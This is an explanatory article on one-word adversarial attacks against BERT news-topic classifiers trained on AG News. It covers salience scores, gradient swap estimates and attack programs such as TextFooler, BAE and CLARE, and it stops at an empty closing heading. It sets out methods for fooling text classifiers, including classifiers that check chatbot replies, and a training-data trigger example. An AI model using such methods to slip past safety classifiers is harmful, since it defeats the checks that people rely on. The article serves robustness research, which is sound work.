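# One-word adversarial attacks on BERT news-topic classifiers and the role of salient words

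## How BERT sorts news by topic, and what a one-word attack is

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. News-topic classifiers use labels such as Sports or Business, and many of them are versions of BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. With suitable training, a BERT model picks the right topic for about 94% of short news stories. But replacing a single word often changes the model's answer, even when a human reader would still choose the original topic. Researchers call a text altered in this way an adversarial example. Much of the work on these examples concerns salient words, which are words that strongly influence the model's prediction. Attackers look for them when choosing what to change, and defenders hope to detect an attacker's word by its strong influence on the prediction.

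### From words to a label

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe a two-stage training procedure. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns of English from unlabelled text, about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The main exercise selects 15% of the word pieces in a passage, blanks out most of them, and trains the model to predict the selected pieces from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task by adding a single new layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples, here news stories with their correct topics. For the tasks in the original work, fine-tuning took an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's specialised computing hardware.

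A fine-tuned classifier first splits the story into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into several pieces. It puts a classification marker in front of the text. It then looks up an embedding for each piece, a list of numbers (768 in the base-size model) that stands for that piece, and adds to it numbers for the piece's position in the text.

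The model then applies twelve attention layers. Each layer replaces the list of numbers at every position with a weighted mixture of the lists at all positions, using weights computed from the lists themselves. After a few layers, the numbers at "bank" reflect its context, such as whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby. Changing one word therefore alters the numbers at every other position too.

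Only the marker's final list of numbers counts for the label. The new layer multiplies it by a table of learned weights and produces one score, or logit, per class. For four classes that table holds 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights, in a model of about 110 million parameters. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Here s(k) is the score of class k and K is the number of classes. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

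A one-word attack aims to change which class that is. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that putting the word "online" into business stories repeatedly caused classifiers to label them as technology news. Take an invented headline, "Retailer's profit climbs as holiday sales beat forecasts", and replace "holiday" with "online". With made-up but plausible scores, the change looks like this:

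| Class | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −1.0 | 0.01 | −1.0 | 0.01 |
| Sports | −2.0 | 0.00 | −2.0 | 0.00 |
| Business | 4.0 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| Sci/Tech | 2.0 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.72 |

The story is still about a shop's earnings, but the label has moved from Business to Sci/Tech.

### AG News and the models trained on it

The four classes in the table are those of AG News, the standard dataset for this task. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built it in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, using 496,835 articles from more than 2,000 news sources. They kept the four largest categories and, for each article, only the title and a short description. The categories differed in size: *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) lists 81,456 World articles and 41,194 in Sci/Tech. To balance the classes, Zhang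 and colleagues randomly chose 30,000 training texts and 1,900 test texts from each, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600. The texts average 43 words. Each has only one label, though a report on a software company's earnings, for example, could reasonably go in either Business or Sci/Tech.

BERT classifies about 94% of AG News stories correctly. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) got 94.6% on the full test set and 94.2% on the 1,000 texts they later attacked, while Xu and colleagues got 93.7%. Much simpler methods come close. Zhang and colleagues got about 89% with a linear classifier that used only word counts, and 92% with weighted counts of phrases up to five words long. So a story's vocabulary largely reveals its topic, and a model can score well on AG News while relying heavily on individual words.

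BERT is old, but models of its size are still used to sort text, largely because they are cheap to run. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got the task as a written prompt without further training. On 3,800 AG News test texts, BERT scored 94.4% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 91.4% for the best Claude set-up and 89.7% for the best GPT-4o one. A million requests cost between 6 and 10 dollars with the BERT-type models and between 276 and 1,272 dollars with the general-purpose ones, which were also slower. Newer language models may well close the accuracy gap, but the price gap is much larger, at one to two orders of magnitude. AG News is also still in use, and *ISBC* (2026), a work on compressing text embeddings,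 analyses all 127,600 of its stories.

Mislabelled news does little harm, but it is worth studying because the same kind of model does jobs where mistakes matter more. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes banks that want a classifier to check each chatbot reply for financial advice before the customer reads it. A one-word change that makes such a classifier miss financial advice could leave the bank liable.

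### When an altered text counts as an adversarial example

Jin and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered text that changes the classifier's prediction while scoring at least a set threshold on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. Their aim is for human readers to give the altered text the same label as the original, find that it means the same, and find that it reads naturally. Xu and colleagues use a similar definition but allow the attacker to replace only one word.

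A one-word flip, a change of predicted label after exactly one word is replaced, is therefore a broader category than a one-word attack. If "Minister quits after dispute" becomes "Goalkeeper quits after dispute", a good classifier should move the story from World to Sports. This flip is not an error, because a human reader would move the story too. Researchers use automatic similarity scores to screen out such cases. Xu and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful only if the similarity between the two texts exceeds 0.8, which they compute with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. These scores only approximate human judgement, so testing whether the altered texts keep their topic requires experiments with human readers.

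Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, as *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022) defines it, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can guide the search with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the black-box setting of Jin and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and get back the predicted label with its confidence score. A public interface that returns probabilities is an example of this setting.

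Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, which Xu and colleagues define as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of test texts the classifier originally labelled correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 texts right and, for 470 of those, an attack finds an acceptable altered version that the classifier labels wrongly. The attack success rate is 50%, and the classifier's accuracy under attack is 47%. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) instead divide by the total number of attacks. They also point out that a looser rule on acceptable changes raises the success rate by giving the search more candidates, even though the classifier is unchanged. Success rates for attacks that may alter ten words also don't apply directly to attacks that may alter only one.

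### What "salient word" can mean

In the original headline, "profit" is probably a salient word, meaning that the classifier's confidence in Business would drop without it. This sense of salience matters to an attacker choosing which word to replace. Jin and colleagues observed that only some keywords strongly influence the prediction, so their attack, TextFooler, ranks the words of each text and replaces the most influential ones first.

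The attacker replaced "holiday" with "online", which does not occur in the original text. "Online" may strongly affect how BERT labels the altered text, and removing it may change the label back to Business. A detector that receives only the altered text can measure the effect of "online" but not that of "holiday", and the two may differ. "Holiday" may have contributed almost nothing to the Business label, in which case the attack replaced a trivial word with a highly salient one.

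"Online" may also be a word that can flip the labels of many stories when an attacker inserts it. Xu and colleagues measure this for a given word and classifier as flip capability, the share of correctly classified texts in a collection whose label changes when the word goes in at some position. A word with high flip capability need not be salient everywhere it occurs. In a story about broadband prices and web browsers, deleting "online" might change almost nothing, because many other words point to Sci/Tech.

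Salience proper belongs to one word in one text, and there are two common ways to measure it. The deletion score is the more direct. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) credits the idea to a 2016 work by Li and colleagues and defines it as the fall in confidence when one word goes:

D(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

Here x is the text, y is the label the classifier predicted for it, and p(y | x) is the classifier's probability for that label. If removing "profit" lowers the Business probability from 0.87 to 0.60, the deletion score of "profit" is 0.27. A negative score means that removing the word raises the label's probability.

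When deleting a word changes the label, Jin and colleagues add a term to the word's score. The score is then the old label's loss of probability plus the new label's gain. In the altered headline, Sci/Tech has a probability of 0.72 and Business 0.27. If deleting "online" changed these to 0.14 and 0.85, the score of "online" would be (0.72 − 0.14) + (0.85 − 0.27) = 1.16, far above what any word could score without changing the label.

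Some researchers replace the word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, which keeps the text the same length. Neither method is a clean test, because a text with a missing word is unlike the texts on which the classifier trained. Devlin and colleagues note that BERT's mask symbol appears in pre-training but never in fine-tuning. Deletion scores are also slow to compute, though they require only black-box access. A 43-word story needs 44 queries, one for the full text and one for each word.

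The gradient score needs white-box access and far less computing. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives it as the length of the loss gradient at a word's embedding:

G(i) = ‖ ∂L / ∂e(i) ‖

In this formula, e(i) is the embedding of word i, and L is the loss, which training tries to minimize and which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Where a word consists of several pieces, Yoo and colleagues average over them. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that a small change in the input changes the output by roughly the gradient times the size of the step, so inputs with larger gradients matter more. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all the words. *Towards Improving Adversarial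 Training of NLP Models* (2021) replaced deletion ranking with gradient ranking in TextFooler, and the attack ran about twice as fast.

The length of the gradient is fast to compute, but it doesn't indicate direction. A large score at "holiday" means that some shift of its embedding would raise the loss sharply, but replacing it with "online" may shift the embedding in a different direction. Deletion removes the whole word, while the gradient describes only a tiny change to its embedding, so the two scores can rank the words of a text differently. For example, if "profit" and "earnings" both point to Business, deleting either one may change little because the other remains, regardless of the gradient at each word.

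Methods for explaining models often disagree in this way. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 said that different methods often gave them conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Yoo and colleagues provide indirect evidence on BERT. They ran the same attack with different rankings on a BERT model that sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative. With many substitute words available, attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time with deletion ranking and 77.6% with gradient ranking. On short film reviews, with the same source of substitutes, gradient ranking did slightly better, 56.6% to 53.6%. Neither ranking is consistently better for an attacker, at least on sentiment, and these experiments did not include news topics. On a related task, *Understanding Text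 Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) relies on earlier tests in which gradient length was the most faithful method for finding lexical shortcuts in BERT, which are single words that a model has come to treat as a sign of a particular label.

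## The arithmetic of a one-word flip

An attacker who uses the gradient's direction as well as its length can estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. The same arithmetic helps separate two kinds of flip, which matter differently to attackers and defenders.

### Estimating what a swap does

Hold every word of a story fixed except the one at position i, and treat the log of the true class's probability as a function of that word's embedding. Close to the old embedding, a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line, so the change is roughly the slope times the step:

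change in log p(y | x) ≈ g(i) · [e(new) − e(old)]

Here g(i) is the gradient of log p(y | x) at position i. The dot multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the products. Since the loss is −log p(y | x), a fall in the log probability raises the loss by the same amount.

Suppose embeddings had two entries instead of 768. In the retailer headline, let "holiday" have the embedding (1.0, 0.0), and let the gradient of the log probability of Business there be (0.6, −1.1). Replacing "holiday" with "festive" at (1.2, 0.1) changes the log probability by 0.6 × 0.2 − 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is almost nothing. Replacing it with "online" at (0.5, 0.8) changes it by 0.6 × (−0.5) − 1.1 × 0.8 = −1.18. The log probability then falls from −0.14 to −1.32, and the probability from 0.87 to 0.27. With four classes, the label must change once the true class drops below 0.25 and can't change while the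 true class stays above 0.5. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the other three classes share the remaining probability.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, introduced this estimate as a way to attack text classifiers. They mostly changed single characters, and they wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b takes 1 away from a's place and adds 1 in b's place, so the estimated rise in the loss J is:

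∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

The word version is the same formula in different notation. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table, so ∂J/∂x(b) equals the loss gradient at that position dotted with e(b).

The estimate is fast because g(i) doesn't depend on the new word. One forward and one backward pass produce the gradients, and each candidate then needs only a multiplication with its embedding. A 43-word story and a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces allow about 1.3 million swaps, and trying them all takes a forward pass for each. Xu and colleagues needed 720 seconds of computing per AG News text to try every swap.

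On AG News, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network, not BERT. By combining several character changes, they made it give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. Sometimes one character was enough. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the label from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%, though the classifier was already close to undecided on that story.

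Whole words were harder, because the estimate ignores meaning. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the correctly classified test reviews. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review changed the label.

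### Where the estimate goes wrong

The straight-line approximation is reliable for small steps, but a word swap jumps from one vocabulary entry to another. *DataDignity* (2026), which traces a language model's answers to particular documents, uses the same kind of approximation, which is accurate only while an adjustable mixing weight in its step is small. An attacker can't make the step smaller in this way because the new word replaces the old one completely.

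In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) compared the estimated and actual changes in loss from one-word swaps in film reviews. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They wanted swaps that lower the loss, whereas an attacker wants to raise it, but the arithmetic is the same.

| State of the model | Loss before | Loss after | Actual change | Estimated change |
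|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| After training, first result | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| After training, second result | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates had the right sign but were between 11 and about 300 times too small. Some of the error may come from the formula, which multiplies the gradient by the new word's embedding and leaves out the old word's. This doesn't affect how new words rank at a given position, but it changes the size of the estimate and how positions compare.

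High confidence adds a further error to the linear estimate. With two classes, log p equals −log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, and its slope is 1 − p. At a margin of 4, p is 0.98 and the slope is only 0.018. A swap that lowers the margin by 6 flips the label and leaves the true class with a probability of 0.12. The estimate predicts that log p falls by only 0.018 × 6 = 0.11, which would leave the probability at 0.88 and the label unchanged. Within one text, this error shrinks every candidate's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, but comparing scores between a confident prediction and a doubtful one is unreliable.

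An attacker can therefore use the estimate to rank swaps and run the classifier on the most promising ones, as Xu and colleagues do. They improve the ranking by starting from BERT's mask symbol instead of the old word. Running the classifier on the masked text measures the effect of removing the old word exactly, so they use the gradient only to estimate the effect of adding the new one. This requires a forward and a backward pass for every position, about 43 of each for an average story. For the same computing time, they still came closer to the brute-force result this way than by starting from the original word.

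### Flips by adding and flips by removing

A label can flip because a story loses one word or because it gains another, and a simplified classifier shows the difference. Assume there are two classes, the margin is the sum of one contribution per word, and any masked word contributes zero. Suppose two stories each start with a margin of 2.5.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the old word | 1.0 | 2.8 |
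| Contribution of all other words | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Original margin | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Contribution of the planted word | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Margin after the swap | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Margin with the planted word masked | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Deletion score of the old word, original text | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Deletion score of the planted word, altered text | 0.44 | 0.00 |

In case A, a flip by adding, the rest of the story supports the true label, but the planted word outweighs it. Masking the planted word brings the margin back to 1.5 and restores the label. In case B, a flip by removing, the rest of the story favors the wrong label, and only the original word kept the prediction correct. Replacing that word with a neutral one flips the label, and so does a substitute that mildly supports the true class, if it contributes less than 0.3. Masking the substitute does not restore the label. These terms are not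 established, and the distinction is inferred from the toy example, not taken from a published finding.

In a real BERT model the contributions don't simply add up, because the attention layers mix the words together. Masking can still separate the effect of losing the old word from the effect of adding the planted one. Masking the old word in the original story produces the same text as masking the planted word in the altered story. If the classifier gives that text the true label, the flip needed the planted word. If it gives a wrong label, losing the old word was enough to cause an error. The test assumes that the mask symbol is neutral, and with four classes the masked text can also receive a label that is neither the true one nor the attacker's.

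Many flips may have mixed causes. Putting the planted word from case A into the story from case B lowers the margin to −2.3. Masking that word leaves the wrong label in place but lowers the classifier's confidence in it from 0.91 to 0.57. A defender who checks only whether the label changes would miss this drop in confidence.

The deletion scores in the table help attackers and defenders in different cases. An attacker who replaces the word with the highest deletion score will readily find flips that depend on removing the old word, but could miss that word in case A, where it scores only 0.11. A defender who looks for a word with a high deletion score in the altered text can find the planted word in case A but not in case B, where it scores zero.

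Xu and colleagues tested both adding and removing words in news stories. They took the ten words with the highest flip capability, removed each from 1,000 training stories that contained it, and inserted each into 1,000 stories that didn't. On AG News, removing the words barely changed the classifier's accuracy, while inserting them reduced it severely. So these words can flip stories when inserted, but the stories that naturally contain them rarely depend on them. Because Xu and colleagues chose the words for their power when inserted, the result doesn't show how many stories depend on some other single word and could be flipped by removing it.

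### Does an attack change salient words the most?

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, derive a more general link between attacks and salience. Their attacker wants the classifier to choose a wrong label and lowers the corresponding loss L by gradient descent. One step of size r moves the embedding of word i to:

e′(i) = e(i) − r × ∂L/∂e(i)

The loss depends on the embedding only through the classifier's confidence F, so the chain rule gives:

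∂L/∂e(i) = ∂L/∂F × ∂F/∂e(i)

The last factor is the gradient form of salience, and the other factors are the same for every word in the text. The size of each word's change is therefore proportional to its salience, so a word with six times the salience of another changes six times as much. Shen and colleagues conclude that salience may help reveal adversarial texts.

The algebra is correct under the derivation's explicit assumption that embeddings can move continuously, but words can't move that way. If the nearest other word is at a distance of 1.0 and the gradient step moves one embedding by 0.05 and another by 0.3, both are still closest to their original words, so rounding to the nearest word leaves the text unchanged. When a swap does happen, its size is the distance between two fixed vocabulary entries, which doesn't depend on the gradient. For example, the distance between "holiday"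 and "online" is the same in every story.

If a swap can move an embedding by at most d, the largest change that the first-order estimate allows at position i is the length of the gradient g(i) times d. An attacker can therefore gain more at positions with longer gradients, provided that the vocabulary has a word in the right direction. But gradient length does not always single out a word. Suppose each word's contribution in the toy classifier is its embedding times one shared list of weights. The gradient is then the same at every position, so all words get the same gradient score, although one may contribute 2.8 and another nothing.

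The derivation also concerns salience in the original text, while a detector receives the altered text. The derivation can therefore be a reason to build a detector, but only tests on altered texts can show whether the detector works.

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) describes a training method that keeps continuous changes closer to real words by moving each embedding only in the directions of its ten nearest neighbouring words. The changed embedding can still fall between words. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared continuous and discrete changes by training their character-level AG News classifier in different ways. Their attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts against the ordinary classifier, 87.4% after training with continuous noise on the embeddings, and 69.3% after training with real character flips. Continuous noise therefore helped, but much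 less than discrete changes, at least for characters.

### Predictive but brittle features

The gradient describes how a swap changes the prediction, but not why one word can outweigh forty others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that an attacker can easily reverse.

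"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary has changed every input in the most damaging way permitted. A brittle feature, which the paper calls non-robust, is useful but not robustly useful.

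In their main experiment, they altered each photograph very slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained new models on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
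| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the wrong class depended on the original one, the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the models must have learned something useful from the tiny alterations. This is strong evidence that brittle features exist and help with ordinary classification. It does not show that every adversarial example comes from such features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that don't exploit them.

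The same definitions apply to words. Let the feature f(x) be +1 if a story contains "Linux" and −1 if it doesn't, and let y be +1 for Sci/Tech and −1 for Business. Suppose the word occurs in 5% of Sci/Tech stories and 0.1% of Business stories, with equally many stories in each class. The average of y × f(x) is then about 0.05, so the feature is slightly useful. If an adversary can replace one word per story, it can add "Linux" to the Business stories and remove it from the Sci/Tech stories where it occurs once, which lowers the average to about −1. By contrast, one replacement changes the share of technology words in a 43-word story by at most 1/43, or about 0.02. A classifier that relied on such shares would be much harder to flip with one word.

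BERT learns to rely on single words when they predict the label. Li and colleagues inserted the symbol "a" only into the World stories of an AG News training set. A BERT model fine-tuned on this data classified 1.5% of ordinary World stories correctly, compared with 93% of the other stories. The symbol predicted the label perfectly, though, and natural words are much weaker predictors.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, applied the brittle-features account to BERT. They added a layer that limits how much information passes from BERT to the final classification, hoping to filter out brittle features. On AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack, limited to changing about 15% of the words, rose from 9.1% to 68.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 94.2%. The gain fits the account, but a layer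 that made the model less sensitive to all changes in its input might also produce it. They checked which words the model relied on only for film reviews, so the check doesn't settle which explanation is right for news.

Two parts of the image result don't carry over to text. People can't see the brittle features in photographs, but readers can see "Linux" and also associate it with technology. They give more weight to the rest of the story. The main experiment is also difficult to repeat with text. A new classifier trained on one-word adversarial examples, labeled with BERT's wrong predictions, might do well just by learning the planted words, whose connection to the topic is obvious to people as well.

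A rival explanation is that a story has so many possible word swaps that even a very accurate classifier may get some wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post on adversarial examples, describes a network that learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors on 10 million random test points, yet it assigned some other points to the wrong sphere. Similarly, if a classifier kept the true label on 99.99% of the 1.3 million possible swaps in a story, about 130 swaps would still flip it, and an attacker needs only one that preserves the meaning. Under this explanation, the words that cause flips should be more or less arbitrary, while brittle features should produce flips by words typical of another class. Xu and colleagues found that seven of the ten words with the highest flip capability on AG News were related to technology, which favours the brittle-features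 explanation for the strongest words.

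## Automated attacks on trained classifiers

Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups wrote programs that search for adversarial examples using only a classifier's outputs. The programs can change as many words as necessary, so a one-word flip occurs when the first change succeeds. Counting these flips gives a first estimate of how often changing one word is enough to change a news story's label.

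### How TextFooler works

Jin and colleagues built TextFooler in 2019. It can be followed on the retailer headline, "Retailer's profit climbs as holiday sales beat forecasts", with invented scores:

1. **Rank the words.** The program computes the deletion score of every word. "Profit" comes first with 0.27, then perhaps "sales". Function words such as "as" leave the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
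2. **Fetch near-synonyms.** For "profit", the program looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Suppose it finds "earnings", "gain", "benefit" and "profitable".
3. **Filter them.** Candidates with a different part of speech drop out, here "profitable". The program then puts each remaining word into the headline and drops any version whose similarity score is too low.
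4. **Try the rest on the classifier.** If any version gets a wrong label, the program returns the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the word that lowers the true label's probability most. Say that is "gain", which takes Business from 0.87 to 0.74. The program then returns to step 2 with "sales".

TextFooler can find only flips that use its candidate words, which are near-synonyms of the words they replace. "Online" is not a near-synonym of any word in the headline, so TextFooler would never try the swap that moved the story to Sci/Tech. Swapping in a near-synonym can flip the label by removing evidence for the true topic, but it adds evidence for another topic only when the near-synonym happens to suggest one.

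On 1,000 AG News stories, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. It changed 22% of the words on average, which is nine or ten words in a 43-word story. The altered text could be hard to read. For example, a story about the phone company Sprint included "about operated a network the chipmaker is consolidation to doing viva television" after the attack.

### What the other attacks changed

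Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took their synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words, and ordered the replacements differently. Their attack, PWWS, starts by finding the best substitute for every word, meaning the synonym that lowers the true label's probability most. It then gives each position a score:

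H(i) = ΔP(i) × exp(S(i)) / [exp(S(1)) + … + exp(S(n))]

ΔP(i) is how much the best substitute at position i lowers the probability, S(i) is how much the probability falls when an unknown-word marker replaces the original word, and n is the number of words. The exponentials flatten the differences in salience, so a word with S = 0.5 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a word with S = 0. A substitute that lowers the probability by 0.20 at the word with S = 0 therefore comes before one that lowers it by 0.10 at the word with S = 0.5.

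PWWS can also replace the name of a person, location or organisation with one of the same type that is common in stories on other topics and absent from stories on the true topic. Such a name can shift the classifier's prediction towards a different label, as "online" does.

Ren and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, an older design than BERT, and lowered their accuracy on AG News from about 90% to between 56% and 57%. They did not attack BERT. A few of the successful attacks shown in their paper changed only one word. In a story about uranium experiments in South Korea, replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" changed the prediction from Sci/Tech, at 74% confidence, to World, at 87%.

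In 2020, three groups replaced the synonym list with a language model, because a synonym list ignores the sentence around a word. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may include "broke" for "poor". The attack ranks words by deletion score, masks the chosen word, and takes the 50 most likely fillers from a BERT model pre-trained to predict masked words. A filler can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning, as "bad" does in place of "good". BAE therefore drops fillers with a different part of speech, and altered texts whose similarity to the original is below 0.8. It can also insert a new word next to the chosen one.

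The attack in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT proposes replacements. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but leaving "cat" visible should keep the proposals closer to its meaning. One pass through BERT also produces candidates for every position. On the same 1,000 AG News stories that Jin and colleagues used, the attack lowered accuracy to 10.6% and changed 15.4% of the words, or between six and seven per story.

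*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which departs further from TextFooler. At each position, CLARE tries replacing the word, inserting a word after it, or merging two neighbouring words into one. A language model proposes words for the edited position, and CLARE keeps those that are probable enough in context and leave the text similar enough to the original. Of these, it picks the one that lowers the true label's probability most.

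CLARE ranks positions by the effect of the finished edit, after finding an edit for each one, while TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack choose the position before the new word. A position can therefore rank first in CLARE even if the old word there hardly matters, as long as the right new word fits. In the AG News story "Yahoo, Adobe team up for new Web services", changing "services" to "Explorer" alone moved the label from Business to Sci/Tech.

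Li, Zhang and colleagues ran three of these attacks against one BERT classifier on AG News. CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts and changed 6.1% of the words, about three per story. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% and changed 7.9% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 56.1% and changed 23.3%. CLARE's variety of edits explains part of its lead, since its success rate fell to 66.7% when it could only replace words and 68.1% when it could only insert them. Nouns made up 64% of the words it replaced.

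### How often one change was enough

Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler, BAE and CLARE on two BERT models, one trained on AG News and one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used 1,000 test texts for each task and counted how many of the successful attacks changed only one word.

| Attack | News: success rate | News: one-word share of successes | News: one-word success rate | Film: success rate | Film: one-word share of successes | Film: one-word success rate |
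|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 17.0 | 11.1 | 72.4 | 49.2 | 35.6 |
| BAE | 19.3 | 35.8 | 6.9 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 27.5 |
| CLARE | 84.4 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 90.0 | 66.2 | 59.6 |

The share of an attack's successes that change only one word is a poor measure of its strength. BAE's share on news is twice TextFooler's, yet it succeeds with one word on fewer stories, 6.9 per 100 correctly classified compared with TextFooler's 11.1. BAE succeeds on few stories overall, and these are probably the ones closest to another label, where changing one word is often enough.

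Garg and Ramakrishnan had already noticed that BAE's replacements were sometimes weaker than TextFooler's against BERT. They suggest that the model proposing the words and the model under attack are too alike, since both start from the same pre-trained BERT, but results from CLARE give this explanation little support. When Li, Zhang and colleagues switched CLARE's language model from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with different pre-training, to BERT itself, the success rate on AG News fell only from 79.3% to 78.4%, though the attack had to change more words. A more likely cause is that BAE masks the old word and then applies strict filters. Many of the 50 fillers will be unrelated in meaning to the old word, so few pass the filters.

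CLARE's 32.6% also needs some care, because its single changes can be insertions or merges, which don't count as one-word flips.

The one-word rates for TextFooler and BAE understate how often replacing a single word could change the label. Both programs start with the word that has the highest deletion score. If no substitute changes the label, they keep the best one and move to the next word, so they never test the second word with the first one intact. A story that took two changes might have flipped with one change somewhere else. Their candidate lists are also short and leave out most words typical of other topics. Xu and colleagues' own attack, which may replace only one word but draws on words known to flip many stories, succeeded on 82.7% of the news stories.

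### Why news stories take more changes

News has a lower one-word share than film reviews for all three attacks. It also has a lower share than the two other two-class tasks that Xu and colleagues tested. The shares for those two tasks are their one-word success rates divided by their overall success rates.

| Task | Classes | Average words | BERT accuracy | TextFooler one-word share | BAE one-word share | CLARE one-word share |
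|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 43 | 93.7% | 17% | 36% | 39% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 32 | 87.7% | 49% | 67% | 66% |
| Sentiment of short sentences | 2 | 20 | 80.6% | 45% | 69% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 2 | 23 | 94.5% | 59% | 82% | 59% |

The news stories are the longest texts, so they have more words that can support the true label, but length can't be the whole explanation. Li, Ma and colleagues also attacked Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which averaged 157 words. BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words, or about six per review, which is roughly the number it changed in a news story a quarter as long.

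Accuracy doesn't explain the gap either. The film-review model is less accurate than the news model, which might make it easier to attack. But the hate-speech model is slightly more accurate than the news model, and its one-word shares are among the highest in the table.

The number of classes may matter more. With two classes, the label changes as soon as the true class falls below a probability of 0.5, whereas with four, the true class can stay on top with a probability just above 0.25. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that PWWS lowered accuracy by an average of 81 points on long film reviews but by 34 on AG News. However, accuracy fell by 39 points on a set of questions with ten topics, so going from four classes to ten did not make the attack less effective. The drops on the two topic tasks were closer to each other than to the drop on the sentiment task.

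This suggests that topics themselves are harder to disguise. A report on a football match names teams, players, a score and a competition, so replacing any one of these with a synonym leaves the others in place. Most near-synonyms of a topic word also belong to the same topic. The sentiment of a short review, by contrast, can depend on one adjective or one "never", and a near-synonym of an adjective often changes how strong the praise is. Xu and colleagues found that removing the words with the highest flip capability barely affected accuracy on news but reduced it more on film reviews. However, the news task differs from the other three in text length, number of classes and subject, and these experiments did not vary these factors separately.

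### Why success rates from different papers disagree

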